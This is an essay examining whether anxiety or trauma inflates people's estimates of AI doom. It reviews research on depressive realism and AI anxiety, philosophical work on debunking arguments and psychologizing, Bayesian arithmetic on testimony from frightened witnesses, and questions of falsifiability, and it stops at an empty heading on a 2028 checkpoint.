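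Research on depressive realism began with a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Yvonne Abramson. *Moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, a LessWrong review of the research, describes how they had students press a button and judge how much influence it had over a light. Students who weren't depressed tended to overestimate their control, while depressed students judged theirs fairly accurately.

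The result became famous, but it has not held up well. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations in favour of depressed participants, who still leaned slightly towards optimism. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study, used the button task and a test of overconfidence with 246 online workers and 134 students. It found no sign that people with more depressive symptoms judged better. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, while symptoms made no difference among the students. Psychologists have argued over whether this counts as a direct replication of the 1979 study.

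Even where the effect does appear, there may be a simpler explanation than insight. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* attributes it to depressed people pressing the button less. Someone who presses it all the time will often see the light come on just afterwards and start to believe that pressing works. Someone who rarely presses it sees fewer of these coincidences, so they are less likely to be misled.

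These results don't support a believer in AI doom who cites their low mood as a sign of clear sight, or a critic who says low mood makes people wrong. In Moore and Fresco's figures, depressed people and others were about equally accurate, and the task was very different from forecasting the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet.

### Anxiety and attitudes to AI

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed American adults about AI, their personalities and their social lives. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, 402 people took the survey in June 2023. AI has changed a lot since then. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world." People who were lonelier, or higher in neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress), had less favourable views of AI. Hedrih doesn't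 report how strong these relationships were.

This study comes close to testing what both Valentine's critics and supporters would like to know, but it asked participants how much they agreed that they worry and didn't ask them for a probability. People who worry a lot will agree with almost any sentence that starts "I worry that". A woman who thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI takeover and lies awake over it would score high, while a calm researcher who puts it at 30% might score low. The result supports the idea that temperament affects how people feel about AI (part of claim 1), but it doesn't make claim 2 more or less likely.

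Other surveys have the same problem or offer even weaker evidence. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* describes a January 2025 survey of 3,270 German adults, in which those with more AI anxiety also tended to report more symptoms of depression and general anxiety. But the scale measures anxiety about how AI changes a person's own life, so a bookkeeper who fears for her job can score high without having thought about extinction. PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* reports that people prone to worry saw AI more negatively in both a British and an Arab sample.

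Some evidence suggests that this is a wariness of new machines in general. *Attitudes towards AI* describes earlier research in which more neurotic people found a lifelike robot eerier than others did, and similar findings for self-driving cars. People don't expect self-driving cars to end civilisation, so if the same people dislike both self-driving cars and AI, their dislike of AI probably owes little to arguments about superintelligence.

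At least one survey did ask about a danger to everyone. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. The researchers suggest that outgoing people find a new technology more exciting. This is another link to personality, but being less outgoing is quite different from being traumatized.

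*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 96% of 300 respondents feared death and 93% felt anxiety about meaninglessness. The researchers connect these figures with rapid progress in AI. But one of the survey items was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety," which people could have agreed with before AI existed. The study had no comparison group and no answers from before ChatGPT, so the figures can't be attributed to AI.

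Jo (2026), a psychiatrist, reviews the field in *Artificial intelligence anxiety* and sorts distress about AI into five kinds, including existential or catastrophic anxiety about the future. She does not consider any of them a separate disorder, and describes a stress response that can amplify weaknesses a person already had. Her view falls between Valentine's and that of people who say their fear comes from the facts. In her account, AI is the stressor, and the person's history affects how badly they take it.

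### Expecting the end of the world

Expecting the world to end is too common to require an unusual trauma. Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans in a national sample thought the world would end within their lifetime. Respondents disagreed about what would cause it and whether to fear it or look forward to it.

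That last difference matters because the belief can evidently be a comfort. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who think they have a part to play in the apocalypse and expect a utopia to follow can tolerate threats that distress others. He was talking about end-of-the-world beliefs in general, many of which are religious. Some people who worry about AI do hope for a utopia if things go well and think their work might help bring it about, so the belief may soothe them more than it scares them.

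A gloomy temperament ought to make people gloomy about many things. The writer on mental disorders who thought that people who fear AI also fear climate change and economic collapse was relying on this. AI Impacts' *Against a General Factor of Doom* checks a few pairs of gloomy questions in a survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers did not look correlated. These were spot checks, and most of the researchers surveyed don't work on AI safety, so they are not the people Valentine has in mind. The post also mentions a graph that suggests some correlation, but the graph comes with a warning that it is full of errors.

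Even a strong correlation between expecting an AI disaster and expecting other disasters could reflect either anxiety or a belief that bears on both. Someone who thinks governments can't cooperate will give higher odds to a nuclear war, a pandemic and an AI disaster, all for the same reason. They could be wrong about governments without being anxious.

### Surveys of the communities themselves

The most direct evidence would come from the people the argument describes. Several surveys cover effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that overlaps heavily with the rationalists. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* analyse 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. The organisers designed that survey to learn about members who were struggling, so it can't show how common these problems are in the movement. In the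 *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results*, average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. The gap may partly reflect the pandemic, which came between those dates, or the kind of people who answer a survey about mental health.

*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* includes figures for people in AI safety. A commenter compared them with figures for academics, which they had gathered with GPT's help. The questions behind the two sets of figures don't match exactly, so only large gaps would mean much.

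| | AI safety | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% (frequent thoughts of this kind) |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24–26.5% |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% (severe) |
| Has considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% |

The commenter doubted that working on AI risk is unusually hard on people, and apart from impostor feelings, the differences between people who work on AI risk and academics in other fields are small. Both groups include many ambitious people with insecure jobs. If the figures are roughly right, they weaken the trauma argument, because the other academics are nearly as unhappy but haven't come to expect the end of the world.

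None of these results includes both people's mental health and their p(doom). LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, also survey their readers, but a published correlation between anxiety and p(doom) from those surveys is hard to find, if one exists. The argument depends on this relationship, and there is no good figure for it yet. The survey organisers could provide one next year by asking about both and publishing the correlation.

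### Which comes first

A correlation from such a survey would not show whether anxiety causes belief in AI doom. Anxiety might raise people's estimates of the risk, but the estimates might also cause the anxiety, or people who spend a lot of time on LessWrong might pick up both there.

Beliefs can cause distress. In a forum exchange titled *Belief in your impending doom is terrible for your mental heath*, one user argued that people who stop believing in heaven seem to cope well enough, then remembered that depression is common among the terminally ill. A patient may become depressed after learning that a scan shows a tumour, but the depression did not cause the scan result.

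To test whether anxiety leads to belief in AI doom, rather than the other way around, researchers could treat the anxiety and see whether the belief changes. They could take 350 anxious people who worry about AI and have signed up for therapy, and randomly assign half to start now and half to start three months later. The therapists would treat the anxiety without discussing whether AI is dangerous. Because the groups are random, any difference between them at the end should come from the therapy. A trial this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the size found in the experiments on induced fear.

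If p(doom) falls further in the treated group, fear was keeping it high, and claim 2 is true of people like these. If their dread of AI fades but their p(doom) doesn't change, claim 1 looks more likely than claim 2. If they become less anxious about everything except AI, their dread of AI probably comes from what they believe about it.

Researchers could also do the reverse and try to change the belief without changing people's general anxiety. They might give half of a group of worried readers the best arguments that AI will turn out fine, give the other half an unrelated text, and ask everyone a month later how they have been sleeping. Guingrich and Graziano did something a little like this when they randomly assigned some participants to talk with a chatbot before the survey. If both experiments found an effect, fear and belief would reinforce each other.

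Where an experiment is impractical, the organisers of an introductory AI safety course could measure students' anxiety and p(doom) before the first reading and again every few months. If the students who began anxious raised their estimates most after reading the same material, that would support Valentine's argument. If calm students raised their estimates and then began to sleep badly, that would fit the people Anna Salamon described, whose troubles began after they encountered the idea. This would be weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because anxious students might differ from calm ones in other ways, such as how much they read.

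Claims about childhood are even harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign childhoods. But some long-running studies have followed thousands of people from birth and recorded neglect, illness and family breakdown before any of the participants had heard of AI. These studies could add a question about p(doom) to their next round at little cost.

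## When the origin of a belief counts against it

If researchers ran the therapy trial and found that calming people down lowered their p(doom), that would support claim 2, that fear inflates the belief. It would not by itself support claim 3, that the belief deserves less weight, because a frightened person can still be right. Someone who can check the arguments for a belief can ignore its origin, and some people say everyone should. But most people who hear that AI may kill everyone are partly taking somebody's word for it, so it matters how reliable that person is.

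### Explaining a belief without refuting it

In the 1940s the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they became so silly. He named it after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Worldview Bulletin quotes, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The claim is true, but his mother dismisses it without checking, saying, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he need never refute anybody.

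Lewis also imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes that he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023); studying the man's psychology won't show it. His wishes become relevant only if the sum is wrong, because they may then explain the mistake. Someone who says that dread about AI comes from a lonely infancy, and stops there, has assumed that the dread is mistaken without checking the arguments for it.

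The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is true or false merely from where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence about benzene, but chemists accept the ring because of experiments, which would be just as good however he had come up with the idea.

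William James, a psychologist and philosopher who had trained as a doctor, attacked a medical version of the fallacy, which he called medical materialism, in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He complained that its followers dismissed Saint Paul by attributing his vision on the road to Damascus to epilepsy, and George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, by blaming his discontent on a disordered colon. James accepted that some bodily process lies behind every religious experience, but he argued that the same is true of the opinions of atheists and doctors, so pointing one out can't show who is wrong. He observed that nobody in the natural sciences tries to refute a theory by showing that its author is neurotic.

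James's argument applies to what Valentine says about bodies. If bodily states explain why some people believe AI is dangerous, they also explain why others believe it isn't. James even thought that a neurotic temperament might make some people more receptive to religious truth, if there is any. Anxious people might likewise notice real danger sooner, though research on whether gloomy people have better judgment gives that idea little support.

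One commenter on Valentine's 2025 post thought the trauma explanation was too much like Bulverism. Another commenter explained the charge. Some people argue that doom is plausible, and somebody else says they are traumatised and concludes that their argument is flawed. But the quality of an argument depends on its content, and being traumatised does not automatically make anyone wrong. This commenter thought the post also claimed that the traumatised group can't judge its own argument. They found this close to gaslighting, even if Valentine meant well.

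Valentine denied being a Bulverist, and by Lewis's definition he isn't one, because a Bulverist assumes the other person is wrong and Valentine doesn't claim that AI is safe. He does claim that people who worry about AI are in no state to judge the risk, and this kind of argument isn't a fallacy. A man who has drunk six pints is in no position to judge whether he can drive, and his friends are right to tell him so. But Valentine would need to show that people who worry about AI are similarly impaired.

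### Causes that do undermine a belief

The drinker's friends are making what philosophers call a debunking argument. He would feel confident whether or not he could drive safely, so his confidence is no evidence that he can.

Lewis allowed for this in a later line of his essay, which separates the ordinary causes of a belief from "a special kind of cause" that we call a reason (quoted by a reader of A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). *You just believe that because* (2010), by the philosopher Roger White, starts with an example of the special kind. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief. If he believed it only because he had always wanted Tom to have a son, that wish would cause his belief without giving him a reason for it.

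Past trauma is not a reason to believe anything about AI, but it can lead someone to believe in AI doom in different ways. It might prompt a woman to spend her weekends reading about AI when her colleagues don't, and she might then believe in the danger because of what she read. In that case, the trauma counts against her belief no more than a friend's recommending the same reading would. But the trauma might instead make her find a weak argument overwhelming, and that would count against her belief.

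Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to say when a person has that problem. She starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. The distinction is roughly the idea that some sentences are true because of their meaning alone. Both groups knew the same arguments, and Cohen was disturbed that he probably held his view because of where he went to university.

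Vavova calls such a factor an irrelevant influence, meaning one that has affected a belief without bearing on whether it is true. Everyone's beliefs have some, so they can't all be grounds for doubt, but some are. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good reasons for a belief could count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova answers that this would let people ignore even proof that someone had hypnotised them. A person who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it even before checking.

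In her main example, you take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. You conclude that they do, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards a particular reading of the data, and that everyone in that half read the data that way. They won't tell you which half you were in.

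You may have read the data correctly, but you can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, you believe it works, and so you must have been in the lucky half. The letter gives you reason to doubt your reading of the data, which is what that reasoning relies on. Vavova proposes that to the extent you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence in it, insofar as you can. "Independent" means that you may not rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. "Mistaken" includes being overconfident or unreliable as well as being wrong.

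If someone has good reason to think that dread distorted how he read the case for AI doom, he can't defend his belief by saying the case is strong, because the dread may have distorted that judgment. He can instead give the same arguments to a friend who doesn't feel the dread. If the friend arrives at a similar p(doom), that is some independent evidence that the dread made little difference.

Vavova's principle also protects a believer from idle suspicion. Anyone, including the experimenter, might have been primed by something, but only the participant has evidence of a 50% chance that he was. Telling a stranger that his fear of AI may date from his infancy only raises a possibility, whereas showing him from his own diary that his p(doom) rises after every bad night gives him evidence. Vavova adds that nobody can correct for an influence without knowing how it worked. If dread has influenced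 his estimate, it is fairly clear that he should lower it, but not by how much, and a frightened man who decides overnight that AI is harmless has probably corrected too far.

White is more doubtful about debunking. As Vavova reports him, he thinks that whatever force these discoveries have comes from something that accompanies them, such as disagreement. On that view, Cohen should worry because clever people at Harvard think he is wrong, and his choice of university only draws his attention to them. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population, nobody would dissent, but their beliefs would still be unreliable. Likewise, if everyone in a group, such as a forum, shared a fear, their agreement would not show that the fear hadn't affected their judgement.

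### What a frightened witness is worth

Someone's alarm about AI is weaker evidence of danger if some people would be alarmed whatever the facts, and a short calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is as dangerous as the worried people say, and then someone who has studied the question tells you that they are alarmed. A share *t* of the people who study the question would be alarmed whatever the facts. The rest respond to the facts, and 80% of them end up alarmed if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. You can't tell which group the person you are talking to belongs to.

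If the danger is real, the chance that this person is alarmed is *t* + 0.8(1 − *t*). If it isn't, the chance is *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*). Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the alarm is in a dangerous world than in a safe one:

(*t* + 0.8(1 − *t*)) / (*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*))

To update, you multiply your odds by this ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If *t* is 0, the ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 9, which is a chance of about 31%.

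| Share alarmed whatever the facts (*t*) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after hearing the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 2.33 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Even if such people make up only a fifth of the total, the alarm shifts your belief about half as far as it would without them. This is the best argument for claim 3, and it doesn't assume that anyone is lying or foolish.

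However, the last column never drops below 10%. Trauma can make an alarm uninformative, but it can't make the alarm evidence that AI is safe. The alarm would be evidence of safety only if people were more likely to raise it in a safe world than in a dangerous one, and past trauma would not make that so.

Someone who raised their estimate of the chance of AI doom from 10% to 31% after talking to a worried friend should go back to 10% on learning that the friend has worried about everything since childhood. This only returns them to where they would have been if they had never met the friend, though the drop can feel like good news about AI. A critic who ends up near zero must have started near zero or have some other argument.

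The share *t* is also easy to confuse with the share of alarmed people who would have been alarmed anyway, which is larger. Take 100 people who study the question, with *t* at 0.5. If AI is safe, 60 of them are alarmed, and 50 of those would have been alarmed regardless. If AI is dangerous, 90 are alarmed, including the same 50. In either case, a critic could truthfully say that most of the alarmed people had made up their minds for bad reasons, but their alarm would still raise the chance of danger from 10% to 14%.

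Most frightened people probably still respond to facts. In experiments, fear shifted people's judgements of risk by about 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose people's sense of how dangerous AI is follows a bell curve, they raise the alarm above some threshold, and fear shifts everybody by that amount. The chance that someone raises the alarm then rises from 80% to about 87% if the danger is real, and from 20% to about 29% if it isn't. An alarm is now about 3 times as likely if the danger is real, down from 4 times, so hearing one still raises a 10% probability of danger to about 25%.

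Several unreliable witnesses can together be as informative as one reliable witness if they reached their views separately. With *t* at 0.5, five independent alarms would raise the probability from 10% to about 46%. If four of the five are repeating the first, they add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 14%. So it matters whether worried researchers outside LessWrong came to their views independently.

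### Looking at the arguments directly

All of this applies to people who know that others are alarmed but don't know their arguments. LessWrong's *screening off* explains why knowing the arguments changes this. Experts believe something because of the arguments for it, so their belief is evidence that the arguments are good. Once you know the arguments, the experts' belief adds no further evidence, and neither does the fact that some of them had unhappy childhoods.

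An exception applies to experts whose beliefs are reliable for reasons other than the arguments they can give. An engineer who has spent years with AI systems may have a sense of how they go wrong that she can't put into an argument. Her opinion and information about her temperament are then both useful, even to a reader who knows every published argument.

Lewis's bank example works because anyone can see the accounts and check the sums. The case for AI doom depends on claims about machine learning, economics and how governments behave, and people who have worked on it for years still disagree. Most readers are more like shareholders who will never see the accounts. If the accountant has reported a healthy balance every year, including the year the firm collapsed, the shareholders would be foolish to ignore that record, though they should still prefer an audit.

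Even a reader who can check every argument sees only the ones that somebody thought of and chose to publish. Suppose there are twenty good points about AI, ten worrying and ten reassuring. A frightened community looks hard for the worrying ones and finds nine of them, but only three of the reassuring ones. A newcomer checks all twelve, finds that each is sound, and concludes that the case for danger is three times as strong as the case against it. Checking the arguments won't reveal the problem, because none of them contains a mistake. She has to ask how hard anyone has looked for the missing points, or read people who wanted to find them.

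This is the most defensible version of Valentine's point about the burning building, which is that proving the danger is real doesn't show how much of the alarm comes from something like trauma. Each argument may hold up when examined, but the feeling has influenced which arguments get attention and how alarming they seem.

He also puts the point more strongly, asking readers to imagine two worlds, one in which we are heading for doom and one in which we are projecting our terror and agreeing with each other about it. He says that we can't use an argument for doom to work out which world we are in, however sound the argument is. This is wrong if he means "sound" in the logician's sense, since a sound argument for doom has a true conclusion and we would be in the first world. His claim is more plausible if he means an argument that *seems* sound, because terror could affect how arguments seem.

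Another commenter objected that people don't need to tell these two worlds apart. Terror can be present or absent whether or not AI is about to kill us, the commenter argued, so people need to work out whether doom is coming and correct for any terror as they do. Valentine agreed, "analyzing from the outside", but worried that people who feel the terror can't correct for it, because it may distort their analysis too. If the distortion is bad enough, he thought, they must deal with it first.

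The commenter replied that when you can't work something out, you act under uncertainty. A finding of terror would make certain arguments useless, but it wouldn't rule doom out. Many people in the community put the chance of doom within ten years at 5% to 20%, and giving somewhat more weight to a good outcome wouldn't change much about what they should work on. The table supports the commenter. Someone whose estimate rests on frightened testimony should lower it to whatever the rest of their evidence supports, and for many people the lower estimate will still be worth acting on. A finding of terror would, however, undermine a 90% estimate based on little except how certain everyone sounds.

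### Applying the test to people who aren't worried

It is just as easy to explain the sceptics' views by their emotions. People avoid the thought that their children may not grow up because they can't bear it. An engineer with shares in an AI company will lose money if governments slow it down. Someone who has just taken out a mortgage and likes her job wants the next thirty years to resemble the last thirty. All of these people may be sincere, and their motives have no bearing on what an AI system will do.

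The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. Suppose some of the people who study the question would be calm whatever the facts, and everyone else responds to the facts as before. If nobody is calm regardless, one person's reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2.7%. If half of them are, it lowers the chance only to 6.9%, and if nine in ten are, only to 9.4%. Denial can stop a reassurance from being evidence of safety without making it evidence of danger. A believer in doom who answers an objection by saying "you just can't face it" therefore makes the same mistake as a critic who attributes belief in doom to trauma.

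If you hear one alarm from a group in which half are always alarmed, and one reassurance from a group in which half are always calm, the two cancel exactly. Your estimate is back at 10%, and you have not yet read the arguments.

Testimony that goes against a person's own leaning keeps its full weight as evidence. If many people in a group would stay calm whatever happened, anyone in it who raises the alarm must be one of those who respond to the facts, so the alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 4. An AI researcher who would much prefer to believe that his life's work is safe, and says that it isn't, deserves more attention than a lifelong pessimist who says the same. By the same reasoning, a reassuring forecast from a habitually frightened person is better evidence for critics of AI doom than one from an investor.

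Real motives seldom bias people in one obvious direction. People who work in AI safety have a financial interest in the danger being taken seriously, and a company might think that a frightening product sounds powerful. The wish for an ordinary life could lead one person to dismiss the risk and another to campaign against it. A critic should be able to say which way a motive biases someone before using it to discount what they say.

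### Whether to raise motives at all

Even where motives are relevant, people disagree about whether it is fair to mention them. In the tenth guideline of *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a guide to clear thinking and joint truth-seeking, former CFAR instructor Duncan Sabien tells people to hold themselves to "the absolute highest standard" when they describe what is going on in someone else's mind. One reader doubted that anyone else would endorse wording that strong, but expected a fair number of LessWrong users to accept the longer explanation beneath it.

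Such a rule need not forbid discussing the psychology behind a belief. In a later quarrel on LessWrong over a comment that explained a writer's views by his state of mind, one reply agreed that such facts can matter. For example, readers of a book on polyamory would want to know that the authors' marriages had failed. The problem was that the comment began with an "if" and then proceeded as though the condition were true. By that standard, *Consider chilling out in 2028* does much better than "Here's the exit".

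Zack M. Davis, who has defended discussing motives, thinks lists like Sabien's are the wrong place to look for the basics. In *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* he grants that most of the advice is sensible, but argues that just as a motor obeys the laws of physics whoever builds it, a productive discussion works by obeying the laws of probability and decision theory. Under those laws, a person's motives are evidence like anything else, as the calculation with *t* illustrates.

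Davis has also disputed the rule that critics should answer a writer's arguments before they criticise the writer. Following it may be good manners, Davis argues, but the order in which a critic presents evidence can't change what the evidence supports. In reply, *Actually, “personal attacks after object-level arguments” is a pretty good rule* defends the rule as good reasoning as well as good manners. Davis is right about an ideal reader, but an ordinary reader who first learns that a writer had a breakdown may never give the writer's arguments a fair hearing, and the rule protects that reader.

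Arbital, a now-defunct site for explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, had a practical version of the rule, which GreaterWrong preserves. For example, anyone who wanted to speculate about why people believe in UFOs first had to link to a page arguing that there are none, and say that the speculation depended on it. If this made the article less fun to read, Arbital's editors considered that a benefit, because psychologizing is fun and they wanted to stop it from taking over.

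A critic who thinks AI is safe could follow Arbital's rule by linking to the best case for safety. Valentine couldn't, because he doesn't think he can show that the worried people are wrong. He asks whether they can trust their own reading of the evidence, so he is closer to Vavova's experimenters than to Ezekiel Bulver. But he is guessing, whereas the experimenters knew what they had put in the video.

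Philosophers have also debated whether it is ethical to psychologize, that is, to explain someone's belief by psychological causes instead of their stated reasons. Flowerree argues in *When to Psychologize?* that we should normally accept a sincere person's stated reasons as their real ones, unless we are in a position to know otherwise. Psychologizing someone wrongly is insulting and shuts their reasons out of the conversation, whereas someone who rebuts an argument has at least considered it. Flowerree thinks we can wrong people in this way even if we outwardly agree and keep the diagnosis to ourselves. She doesn't object to tracing how someone came to hold their values while accepting that they do hold them, and thinks this can make us kinder.

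Her standard is hard to meet with claims about a stranger's infancy, but people's inconsistencies sometimes reveal that their stated reasons aren't the whole explanation. Flowerree describes a manager called Jim, who rejects a woman for being aggressive and loud, then hires a man for the same traits. Jim gives his reason sincerely, and it does influence his decision, but only in combination with an attitude to women that he would deny having. Somebody who treats expert worry as decisive about AI but dismisses expert reassurance about nuclear power or vaccines may have a similar problem. A critic can point out this inconsistency without speculating about the person's childhood.

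Alex Worsnip (2026), in *In Defense of Psychologizing*, disagrees with Flowerree. He denies that psychologizing is necessarily uncivil or disrespectful, and argues that it is often the only practical way left to criticise a view, because rebutting someone's stated reasons has limits. The AI debate gives him some support. Both sides have exchanged the same arguments about instrumental convergence for well over a decade, and when neither changes its mind, it is natural to wonder what else explains their positions. But each side will wonder this about the other, and both can use Worsnip's defence.

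Some critics object to debunking particular people but not to impersonal theories about where beliefs come from. *The Debunking of Debunking*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that the usual objections apply just as well to impersonal theories. A theory about LessWrong users names nobody, yet every user can work out that it may be about them. The post treats silence about motives mostly as a way to avoid fights. It says that someone whose only aim was to tell an audience the most relevant truth "probably should humiliate many people", since hidden motives are common and often bear on the debate.

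None of these objections applies to someone who examines their own motives. A woman who asks whether her belief in AI doom comes from dread rather than evidence isn't insulting anyone or shutting anyone out of the conversation. She can also check things that no critic could, such as whether she had read anything new in the week her estimate of the risk doubled.

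## Whether the claim can be tested

Several readers of "Here's the exit" complained that nothing they said could count against its claim. Near the end of the post, Valentine imagines a reader asking about the real AI problem. He replies that the need for an answer comes "from the addiction to the game", and calls this a complete answer. He therefore treats a reasonable question, whether AI is dangerous, as a symptom of the addiction.

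One commenter thought this reply would work on anyone who cares about anything. If a Red Sox fan says he just likes baseball, you can tell him he is addicted to suffering and treat his protests as a symptom of the addiction. Another asked whether the FBI would try to free someone from a cult by telling him his anger proved them right. The critic who went through the post line by line accused Valentine of setting up a general system for dismissing counterevidence.

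### Popper's complaint about psychoanalysis

The philosopher Karl Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis. As a young man in Vienna he worked with Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. In 1919 Popper told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler explained it at once, though he had never met the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to it.

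Popper later imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dies trying to save a child. A follower of Freud could say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has put his repressed impulses to good use. A follower of Adler could say that both feel inferior, and that one needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the other that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that these theories would fail to explain. Their admirers considered this a strength, but he considered it a weakness. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers who measured it during an eclipse in 1919 could have found that he was wrong.

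Popper also noticed that believers in psychoanalysis said people rejected it because of repressions that needed treatment. Valentine's account can explain away objections in a similar way, because panic, numbness and a blank mind can all count as signs of old pain.

Popper thought an untestable theory could still be true, and he believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later argued that Popper was wrong to call Freud's theory untestable, because many of Freud's claims could be tested and Freud gave some of them up when the evidence went against them. The same theory can be testable or not depending on how its supporters respond to contrary evidence. A therapy trial could test the idea that dread inflates p(doom), but not if the idea's supporters dismissed a negative result by saying that the therapy had not gone deep enough.

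### Valentine's replies

In 2022 a critic told Valentine that he wrote "in a gaslighty way", disarming people's critical responses so that they would accept his view. The critic acknowledged that someone who has watched others recover may have good reason to write this way, but warned that it can plant a hostile story in a reader's mind. Valentine denied doing it. He said that he did not care whether people accepted his view and that he had not tried to set out a rigorous model.

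The critic suggested that the post should have said at the start whom it was for. Valentine thought this might have been a good idea, since it could have helped other readers "relax a bit more". The critic then pointed out to other readers that Valentine had again attributed the problem to readers being tense, without considering that the post might be flawed.

By 2025 he had a better answer. When someone compared the trauma explanation to Bulverism, he said he hoped to name clear signs that would show whether he was right or wrong, and then check them. He said he would still point out when a reaction that seemed to contradict his theory actually fitted it, so that any refutation would be real.

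A post by Scott Alexander described patients with absurd beliefs who gave them up for a few minutes after someone put ice-cold water in one ear, and who later denied ever having given them up. Yudkowsky tried the experiment on himself and reported that he had not changed his mind about anything important. Others had to point out to him that the theory predicted he would say this. Valentine thinks people make this mistake all the time when studying their own minds.

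He is right that Yudkowsky's report settled nothing, but the theory can still be tested. A friend in the room could have written down what Yudkowsky said while the water was in his ear. Someone's claim to be calm about AI is similarly weak evidence, but other people can check it against records that don't depend on the person's view of themselves.

One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed testing the claim by measuring the moods of people who worry about AI. Researchers could use the PANAS, a standard mood questionnaire, or heart rate readings from a smartwatch if they distrust questionnaires. They could check whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, and better after becoming convinced that there isn't any. They could also check whether worried people who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the danger, as well as happier.

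Valentine said he loved this line of research but warned that it would be hard to do properly. He said he was poorly suited to running the study himself but offered to help design it. A heart monitor can show that someone is under strain but not that the strain raised their p(doom), so the exercise study would be more informative than heart monitoring, as long as it had a comparison group.

### Forecasts of doom are hard to test too

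Valentine makes a similar complaint about people who predict doom. He had hoped their forecasts would soon prove right or wrong, and was disappointed to learn that most of the dates were a decade away. If there is no way to tell for at least ten years, he wrote, "That starts to sound an awful lot like astrology."

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and that "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". They think the book's theory would most naturally predict that we would. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares protect the theory from this evidence by saying that today's language models give little evidence about their own motives. The three critics have an interest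 in this debate because they run Mechanize, a company whose opponents say its work will destroy the world.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, objected to the demand that only observations count as evidence. Arguments can be evidence too. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will collapse under a full train has learned something, even if only empty trains have crossed it so far, all of them safely.

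A defender of the worried side argued that a forecast can be easy to test against one rival view and impossible to test in time against another. The example was a dog in a burning room. Someone predicts that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter, and the dog will burn to death. A neighbour who thinks the fire will go out can test this within minutes by checking whether the room gets hotter. A neighbour who agrees that the fire will grow, but thinks the dog will somehow be fine, can't test it until the end. Likewise, people who predicted powerful, general AI agents took a real risk of being wrong compared with those who thought such systems were centuries away, but that prediction didn't distinguish them from people who expected the same agents and thought they would be harmless.

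Forecasts of doom are hard to test because the decisive event comes last, and if it happened nobody could learn from it. Valentine's claim is easier to test because the people it describes are alive and could fill in a questionnaire now.

### The January 2028 checkpoint

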